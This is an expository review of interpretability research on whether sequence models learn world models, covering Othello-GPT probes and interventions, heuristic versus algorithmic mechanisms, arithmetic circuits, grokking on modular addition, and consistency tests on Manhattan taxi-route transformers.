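The finished probe has 64 × 3 = 192 rows. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and its score is high when the activations point that way. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, so it can compute little itself. A nonlinear probe adds another layer and calculates z = A max(0, Bh), where A and B are tables of learned weights.

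Li and colleagues' linear probes labelled at most 79.6% of squares correctly on the trained network. Linear probes reached 73.3% on a network with random weights, because even a random network passes on some information about its input. The nonlinear probes reached 98.3% on the trained network but only 74.6% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a way that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

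### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned that conclusion by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75% for black and white.

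A little algebra explains the difference. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it doesn't. The disc is black when t and m are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the activations contain t and m separately. A linear probe for colour then has to find numbers a, b and c that make

at + bm + c

positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two black cases, the formula gives a + b + c and −a − b + c. These add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions.

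With the new labels, the probe only has to read m. A nonlinear probe can also combine t and m, which would explain why it succeeded with the old labels. If so, the nonlinear probe computed part of the answer itself, though only a small last step.

The relative labels, mine and yours, also suit the task because the same network predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colours of all the discs turns Black's legal moves into White's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found the same pattern. The accuracy of their linear probes was about 75% in every layer for black and white, but for mine and yours it rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

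### What counts as a high score

Guessing "empty" every time is right for about 47% of squares. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a better baseline from the move list, using simple facts about each square, including whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how long ago. It labelled about 80% of squares correctly without working out which discs had been flipped.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
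|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each square and move number (Nanda and colleagues) | Black/white/empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, random network (Li and colleagues) | Black/white/empty | 73.3% |
| Nonlinear probe, random network (Li and colleagues) | Black/white/empty | 74.6% |
| Disc placement without flips (Garg) | Black/white/empty | 80% |
| Disc placement without flips (Garg) | Mine/yours/empty | 81% |
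| Linear probe, trained network (Nanda and colleagues) | Black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, trained network (Nanda and colleagues) | Black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, trained network (Nanda and colleagues) | Mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Nanda and colleagues also report figures of 34% to 37% for a random network, but these are hard to interpret because a probe could do better by always answering "empty". Li and colleagues' figures are a more useful comparison.

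Garg measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

By this measure, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap. The linear probe for black and white scored below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computed any flips. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies and regards the results as lower bounds. A baseline that estimated some flips would be harder to beat.

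### Did the probe do the work?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the original nonlinear probes calculated the board themselves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their method came from research on language, where a probe might learn to label "walk" a verb by memorizing the word. In the control, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random grammatical label, relabels the text to match, and trains the same kind of probe on it. Because the labels are random, the network is unlikely to represent them, so success should come from the probe's memorizing. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random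 one. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its own probing method, which prompts a language model for the answer, scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 percentage points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

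In the Othello studies, comparisons with random networks and Garg's baseline test whether training added anything beyond what is easy to extract from the move list. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" does well on this test, since it can do little computation and still far outperforms a baseline that could use nonlinear methods.

### Does the network use the board?

Interventions on the encoded board can show whether the network uses it to choose its moves.

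After Black plays C5 and White plays C4, Black's legal moves are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. If the disc on D4 were black instead of white, D3 would become illegal, and B4 and F4 would become legal. If the network uses its encoded board, changing D4 to black in the activations should change its predictions in the same way.

Li and colleagues made such edits with the nonlinear probe. They computed the probe's error L against the altered board and repeatedly changed the activations to reduce it:

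h ← h − α ∂L/∂h.

The number α sets the size of each change. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the activations for one position rather than the weights. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in turn, because otherwise later layers brought back information about the original board.

The test used 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't, and errors were moves that the network wrongly included or left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The second result is especially informative because no training game could have contained those boards, so the network could not have memorized their legal moves.

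Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they emptied a square. This is stronger evidence than the earlier edits, because adding a single direction is less likely to produce the right answer in some unrelated way. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several squares at once, and the errors remained close to zero.

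Some networks encode the board without using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer networks, the smallest of which chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from these networks, but editing this encoded board did not have the expected effect on the predictions. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. The network may have already used the board information in earlier layers.

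The network probably also has ways to find legal moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Editing the board representation still worked at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Perhaps simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty, and later layers use the board to refine the answer.

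### The experimenter chooses the target

A probe can only find what its labels describe. Linear probes for black and white failed mostly because of the labels the experimenters chose, although the failure seemed to reveal something about the network. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

The same network's activations also reveal which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 in a test against the altered board. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the opponent. They did not test whether the network uses these distinctions.

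Researchers also choose the form of the probe. The usual linear probe learns 192 separate directions, treating squares such as D4 and D5 as unrelated. Lee and colleagues built a probe that learns one set of numbers for each square and another for each label, then combines them. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. Two probes can therefore read the board equally well but suggest different accounts of how the network stores it. Neither probe shows whether the network updates the board with one general procedure or many local ones.

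### Seven language models

Othello-GPT is one small network, so its representation of the board could be a peculiarity of its design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same data: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They tested each with and without earlier training on language, and varied the number of Othello games used for training.

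After training on all the synthetic games, every model had an illegal top choice less than 0.1% of the time. With 20,000 games, the error rate was between 23.7% and 41.5%. Pretraining on language often made the results worse. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% even after training on all the synthetic games.

Yuan and Søgaard object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges information as a whole. They compared the models' final-layer activations at the same points in the same games. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then measured how similar the directions of the aligned activations were, with 100% meaning the same direction. The similarity was between 69.2% and 93.1% when the map was learned from matched examples, and between 72.6% and 97.2% when it was learned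 without them. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

That conclusion goes too far. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on the synthetic data. Models can resemble one another because they all encode the move number or the list of occupied squares, without agreeing on the colours of the discs. A comparison with untrained models would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input. The study best supports the claim that many designs can learn to predict legal moves. It provides much less direct evidence about the board than probes and interventions do.

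### Networks trained on several sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, asked what happens when the same moves can produce different boards. They created three variants of Othello:

| Game | Legal moves | Effect of a move |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must trap opposing discs | All trapped discs change colour |
| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Only the two outermost trapped discs change colour |
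| DelFlank | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | Trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | Same as Classic, but with scrambled names for the squares | Same as Classic |

DelFlank also starts from a more spread-out position. Chawla and colleagues trained networks the size of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of one kind, or on 40 million split equally between two kinds. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 means giving all moves equal probability and 1 means matching the correct probabilities. Every network scored at least 0.98.

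The mixed networks represented the board similarly across games. A probe trained on Classic positions could edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank nearly as effectively as a probe trained on that game. With Iago, the two sets of probe directions had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. Applying a single rotation to one set in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes given the same treatment. The network had therefore learned nearly the same arrangement of directions for both games, apart from the rotation.

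A long series of opening moves can be legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leave different colours on the board. The network then needs to predict moves for both games. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers, which respond mainly to squares whose colours differ between the two games. Before any edit, Classic moves received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing the components toward Classic raised this share to 68%, and pushing them toward NoMidFlip reduced it to 1%. Steering another attention head in the fifth layer, as a control, left the share unchanged. The network thus represents the board in largely the same way for both games and uses a small, separate mechanism to choose the rules.

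Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and used a single architecture, so they can't show how often training produces this arrangement. They also tested no more than two games at a time.

The network trained on Classic and DelFlank behaved differently. Random DelFlank games rarely stay legal under Classic rules for long. Of 20 million, about 19,500 still fit both sets of rules at move 5, and only about 19 at move 10. A longer sequence that fits both therefore almost certainly came from a Classic game, so favoring the Classic board is sensible. On such sequences, probes read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The network kept an accurate DelFlank board only on the kinds of sequence where that board had been useful during training.

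## One algorithm or many local rules

Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, and editing the encoded board changes the moves the network predicts. These results don't show how the network works out the board or chooses moves from it. An ordinary program needs only one short procedure, which works the same way everywhere on the board. After every move, it checks all eight directions from the new disc and flips any opposing discs that disc has trapped. A network could reach nearly the same answers with thousands of separate rules that each cover a few squares, and a board probe could not distinguish those rules from the single procedure.

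In 2024, researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics", a collection of independent rules whose contributions add up to an answer. By contrast, small networks trained on modular addition learn a compact algorithm that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry.

### A rule about four squares

In each layer of a transformer, simple units called neurons process the information that the attention heads have brought in. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. When the sum is high enough, the neuron becomes active and adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the activations. Researchers can compare that pattern with the probe directions to see which squares the neuron pushes towards "mine", "yours" or "empty".

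Working out which squares are empty takes little computation. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the input for each move already marks its square as occupied, and some attention heads in the first layer pass this information to other points in the game.

Colours are harder. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines one neuron, L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second of eight layers, counting from 0). If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Here "yours" means the discs of the player who moved to A4, because it is now the other player's turn. The rule is a reasonable guess because D4, a centre square, is always occupied, so the line from A4 to D4 is full and the new disc may well have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But the rule doesn't check colours, and the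 move may have trapped discs in another direction instead.

The researchers checked the neuron in 50 games:

| When a player moved to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 were both "yours" after the move | 37 | Active, and right about both squares |
| B4 or C4 was empty | 6 | Inactive |
| B4 or C4 was "mine" after the move | 7 | Active, and wrong about at least one square |

In the seven games where the neuron pushed the wrong way, the network still labelled the squares correctly by layer 4 at the latest.

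An earlier neuron, L0N377, checks whether B4 is empty. It activates when a player moves to A4 while B4 is empty, and then suppresses L1N421. If B4 is already occupied, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from the move that filled it, which keeps L0N377 inactive. The researchers did not trace the corresponding check on C4.

L1N421 accounts for only part of the labelling, even on its own squares. In one position from the first game examined, the network had no clear label for C4 after layer 0 and correctly labelled it "yours" after layer 1. The neuron supplied about 37% of that change, and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activity, so the rule explains roughly 22% of the change.

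The rule for L1N421 also does not hold in other parts of the board. For example, it fails on the line from A5 to D5, even though that line has the same shape and also ends on a centre square. A general flipping procedure would treat both lines alike.

One neuron isn't enough evidence of how the whole network works. The 2024 researchers found a broader sign of local rules in the probe readings, which often rose and fell between layers 0 and 4 before settling. Many imperfect rules that partly cancel each other would produce this pattern.

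### Neurons that recognise legal moves

There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, counting every square, direction and length. The researchers looked for neurons that detect them, treating a neuron as a detector that reports a pattern whenever its activity exceeds a threshold. They scored each neuron by

F1 = 2pr / (p + r),

where p is the share of its reports that are correct and r is the share of the relevant positions that it catches. A perfect detector scores 1.

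Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Each detected a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Of those patterns, 76 cannot occur, because they are for moves to the four centre squares, which are never empty. Without them, coverage was about 81%. When the researchers accepted any neuron with a score above 0.9, coverage of the full 1,036 rose to 90.6%.

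To test whether these neurons affect the output, the researchers ablated them, which means deleting their contribution. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of 1.5% and changed that of other squares by only 0.03%, so the effect was small but specific to that move. In layer 7, the last one, ablation raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random play.

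They also found "clock neurons", whose activity depends more on the move number than on the moves themselves. The move number helps predict which squares are legal, because corners and edges cannot be legal in the first few moves and are more often legal late in the game.

The researchers could not rule out that Othello-GPT contains a single succinct algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that it does not.

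### An automated search for rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks, to predict its activity from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree with at most four checks in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its predictions became much worse when they deleted the neurons instead.

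A finer test used pairs of patterns that make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. The researchers ablated only the neurons that their trees associated with one pattern of each pair. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where the targeted pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 where the other pattern did. For squares outside the central four-by-four area, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34.4% of cases with the targeted pattern, compared with 7.9% with the other. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases outside the central area, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must support it too.

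The method may also miss rules that involve too many squares for its trees. A pattern with three trapped discs involves five squares, but each path through a tree can test at most four.

The many rules seem to share one representation of the board. Singh and colleagues erased the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe, but the new probe did no better than chance. If the network kept a second copy of the board there, a linear probe could not read it.

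Singh and colleagues cite Jim Maar's 2025 post "Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model", which identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. These circuits do not fit an account based only on isolated neuron rules about a few squares. They are mild evidence against that account, because a network can use both such circuits and local rules, and more than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no short description yet.

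### What a fixed number of layers allows

Readers of the 2024 work objected that a transformer may have few better options than many local rules. A program that replays a game computes each board from the previous one. A transformer cannot do this, because each layer can read only what earlier layers produced for earlier moves. If the network finishes its board in layer 5, layers 0 to 5 cannot use that board when processing the next move, and by layer 6 it is too late to start computing the new one.

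The discs a move flips in Othello can depend on earlier flips. Othello-GPT's games start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, and White's reply at C6 turns it white again. To compute the second flip, the network must first compute the one from C5. If each layer could compute the flips from one move, eight layers would cover only eight moves of a game that can last 60.

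A network can shorten some long calculations by combining steps. For example, it can add 60 numbers in six rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Othello moves are harder to combine because the effect of two moves depends on the colours already on the board, so a summary of both would have to cover every board on which players could make them. A recurrent network, like the LSTM in the Nim experiments, does not need this shortcut because it updates its memory after every item.

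The network therefore has to use information about earlier moves before that information is final. One reader argued that a sensible way to do this is to use rules that are probably right and have later layers correct their mistakes. If the network instead finished one half of the board before starting the other, much of its capacity would go unused whenever all the play was in one half. A general rule for legal moves would not obviously save anything either, because the network would still have to apply it to every square at once.

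Another reader questioned whether the contrast between an algorithm and a bag of rules makes sense for parallel computation. A computer running a short program to find legal moves carries out a long series of local checks. If it made all the checks at once, they would look like many unrelated rules. Complexity theorists have a similar problem with circuits, because each circuit handles inputs of only one size. They call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate all of them. By analogy, a set of local rules could count as one algorithm if a short description generates the whole set.

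This standard separates two kinds of neuron in Othello-GPT. One sentence is enough to specify all 1,036 legal-move patterns, so neurons that detect them accurately could together amount to the general rule, written out square by square. Neuron L1N421 is different because its rule ignores colours, so copying it to every line on the board would not produce the rules of Othello.

The objection gives a good reason not to treat local rules as a failure of learning, but they are still less trustworthy than a single algorithm. A program that applies one procedure everywhere is either right everywhere or wrong in a systematic way that a few tests can expose. Othello-GPT's training adjusted each neuron separately, so a rule for a rare position can be wrong even when the corresponding rules for other positions are right.

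### How language models add

Depth is less of a problem for language models when they add two short numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues still found that they use a bag of heuristics. They studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern, such as an even first number or an answer within a certain range.

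Ablating all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Every problem fits several patterns at once, so accuracy did not fall to zero. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, but these heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

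The researchers also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. The model already relied on heuristics at the earliest stage where it did arithmetic well, and ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Training refined these heuristics but never replaced them with something more compact.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represented each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. The researchers call the combined shape a helix.

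To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number into its activations. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21, nearly as much as inserting the real activations (8.34). A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Later layers contained a helix for the sum of the two numbers, which the researchers take as evidence that the models add by rotation.

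The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the circle of 10 can be active for answers ending in 4, so on its own it looks like a heuristic for those answers. Many such neurons, all reading from one shared set of circles, would be more systematic than a bag of unrelated rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard these periodic features as only part of the mechanism. The other account leaves the addition step unexplained, since Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find how the models turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98%.

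### Modular addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case of a compact learned algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights and activations. The network represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation.

An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so the network would store a number n as cos(30°n) and sin(30°n). To add 10 and 3:

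1. Store 10, at 300°, as a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Store 3, at 90°, as a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1.
2. Combine them with the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1.
3. Give every possible answer c a score of cos(30° × (10 + 3 − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c = 1.

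The neighbouring answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, so a little noise could cause an error. The network therefore uses several circles, on which each step covers a different angle, and adds up the scores. Here is the result with a second circle whose steps are 150°:

| Answer c | 30° steps | 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
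| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads the next-best answers by 1 instead of 0.13. The network trained by Nanda and colleagues used five circles. Ablating any one circle made its predictions worse, while deleting everything in the output that did not belong to the five circles reduced the error by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies almost entirely on the circles.

#### Clocks and pizzas

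Other networks appeared to solve the problem differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above "the Clock" and describes an alternative, "the Pizza", which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, 15° clockwise from 12. So does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This doesn't work for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

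With only one circle, the Pizza method can't distinguish the sums of pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. Even this compact algorithm therefore consists of several imperfect copies that make up for one another's errors. Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one method to the other.

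Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two methods are the same. They analysed whole groups of neurons together, including those in the networks Zhong and colleagues published. The supposed Clock network arranged its numbers in the same disc as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. If they are right, the details of the second step above need revising, but the method still uses circles and is still compact. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle.

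### Grokking, and when compact solutions win

The modular addition networks memorized sums before they learned the compact algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking.

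The change was less sudden inside the network. Because the researchers knew which circles the final network used, they could measure how much an unfinished one depended on them:

| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorized the training sums and did not use the circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to depend on the circles more and more, but still did badly on unseen sums |
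| 9,400 to 14,000 | It lost its memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped |

The process was driven by weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks the weights, so a network keeps only those that reduce its errors. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay and did not happen without it or a similar technique. With enough training data, the network learned the general method without delay.

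*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Both can fit the training sums, but weight decay favours the circuit that does so with smaller weights. More data should help the generalizing circuit, because the memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while the generalizing circuit's trigonometric algorithm stays the same size.

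The result extends beyond small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined image generators trained on sums in which pictures stood for the numbers. When each number had one fixed picture, the generators also grokked and combined periodic features using the same trigonometric formulas.

The explanation applies less clearly to Othello-GPT. A network that memorizes sums does badly on new ones, but Othello-GPT's local rules work well in new games, where its top choice is almost always legal. The two competing solutions, local rules and a general procedure, both generalize, and the general procedure may not fit into eight layers. The network also has plenty of room for local rules, with 25.3 million adjustable values by Cao and colleagues' count.

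One reader of the 2024 work proposed training a narrower, deeper network on a smaller but more varied set of games to see whether it groks, which could help separate these explanations. If the network learned one flipping procedure for the whole board, that would suggest that Othello-GPT learned local rules because of its shape and training data, and that the game does not require them.

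## Testing whether an implied world is consistent: city maps and chess

Checking whether a model's outputs could all come from one consistent world is quicker than tracing the network's rules neuron by neuron, and it requires only the outputs. In 2024, researchers applied such a test to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns, but a map drawn from their routes contained streets that could not exist. In 2026, other researchers found an accurate map inside one of the same models, so inconsistent routes do not prove that a model lacks a map.

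### Why legal moves are weak evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, more than 99% of possible positions have no full column. So a program that picks columns at random will almost always move legally, even though it contains no information about the board.

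A model whose next moves were exactly right after every possible history would reproduce the rules perfectly. But a model can get nearly every next move right and still reproduce the rules poorly, because two states may allow the same next moves and differ only in the moves they allow much later. In the Connect Four variant, a column with 10 discs and a column with 20 allow the same moves until players have dropped another 980 discs into each.

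The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the theory of formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a fair test has to look beyond the next move. Vafa and colleagues built two such tests, called compression and distinction, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

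### A city with six intersections

Suppose a city has two rows of three intersections, numbered 1 to 3 along the top and 4 to 6 along the bottom, and every street is one-way:

| Intersection | East leads to | South leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | no street | no street |
| 4 | 5 | no street |
| 5 | 6 | no street |
| 6 | no street | no street |

A model that always answers "east" gives a legal move at every intersection that has an exit, so it gets a perfect score on a test of whether next moves are legal.

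The compression test takes two histories that reach the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. From intersection 1, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to intersection 5, where the only legal move is east. A model fails if it allows only east after "east, south" but both east and south after "south, east". The always-east model passes because it allows the same continuations after every history.

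The distinction test compares histories that reach different states. Intersections 1 and 2 allow the same next moves, east and south. The shortest routes that are legal from 1 but not from 2 are "east, east", "east, south" and "south, east, east". Recall is the share of these routes that the model accepts from 1 and rejects from 2, and the always-east model has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct. A model that separated the two intersections only by "east, east" would have a recall of one third and a precision of 1.

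Real models give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its steps has a probability above 1%. In the compression test, they sample 30 continuations after one history in a pair and check whether the model accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them.

### The Manhattan taxi models

The street map in the study has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states. The destination is included because stopping is legal only there.

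Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route between intersections: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal top choice | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
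|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models trained on efficient routes did badly on both tests. The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests.

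A model can have a compression score of 0.50 without confusing half of the intersections. If each of the 30 continuations has 20 moves, a pair has to pass 600 checks, and a model that failed one check in 1,000, independently each time, would pass only about 55% of pairs. When Vafa and colleagues looked at only the next move, the random-walk model's compression score was 100%. The low score on full routes could therefore come from a confused map or from occasional errors that add up.

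Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Othello-GPT's local rules together thus behave almost like one consistent set, at least on histories like those it was trained on.

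The team gave language models a simpler version of the tests, using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, for a compression score of 0.21.

### Detours and impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues simulated road closures by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one, so that the model had to find a new route from wherever that turn led. Replacing 1% of turns at random cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half of its turns were replaced at random, and 74% when three quarters were. When three quarters of its turns were instead replaced with the legal turn it rated least likely, 51%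 of its routes were valid.

To draw the map that a model's routes imply, the researchers sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations. They kept the real intersections and used a real street whenever one fit. When a route made an impossible turn, they added a made-up street, choosing the one that made the largest part of the remaining route valid. The resulting map for the random-walk model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

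As a control, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled random turns at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors distort the map more than random ones do. The control does not rule out errors in which the model has a good map but the wrong position on it. Its next turn might then be legal at the assumed intersection but impossible at the actual one.

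### An accurate map and a wrong position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found this kind of error in the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over moments when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. On new rides, these directions identified the current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

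The researchers then changed the taxi's position as represented in the model's activations. They began with a taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the activation direction for its intersection, and added the one for another intersection next to the destination, where the correct turn was different. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without an edit.

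The evidence for streets is good but less complete. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and supplied a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. A separate part of the activations encoded the destination's compass bearing. Deleting that part left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

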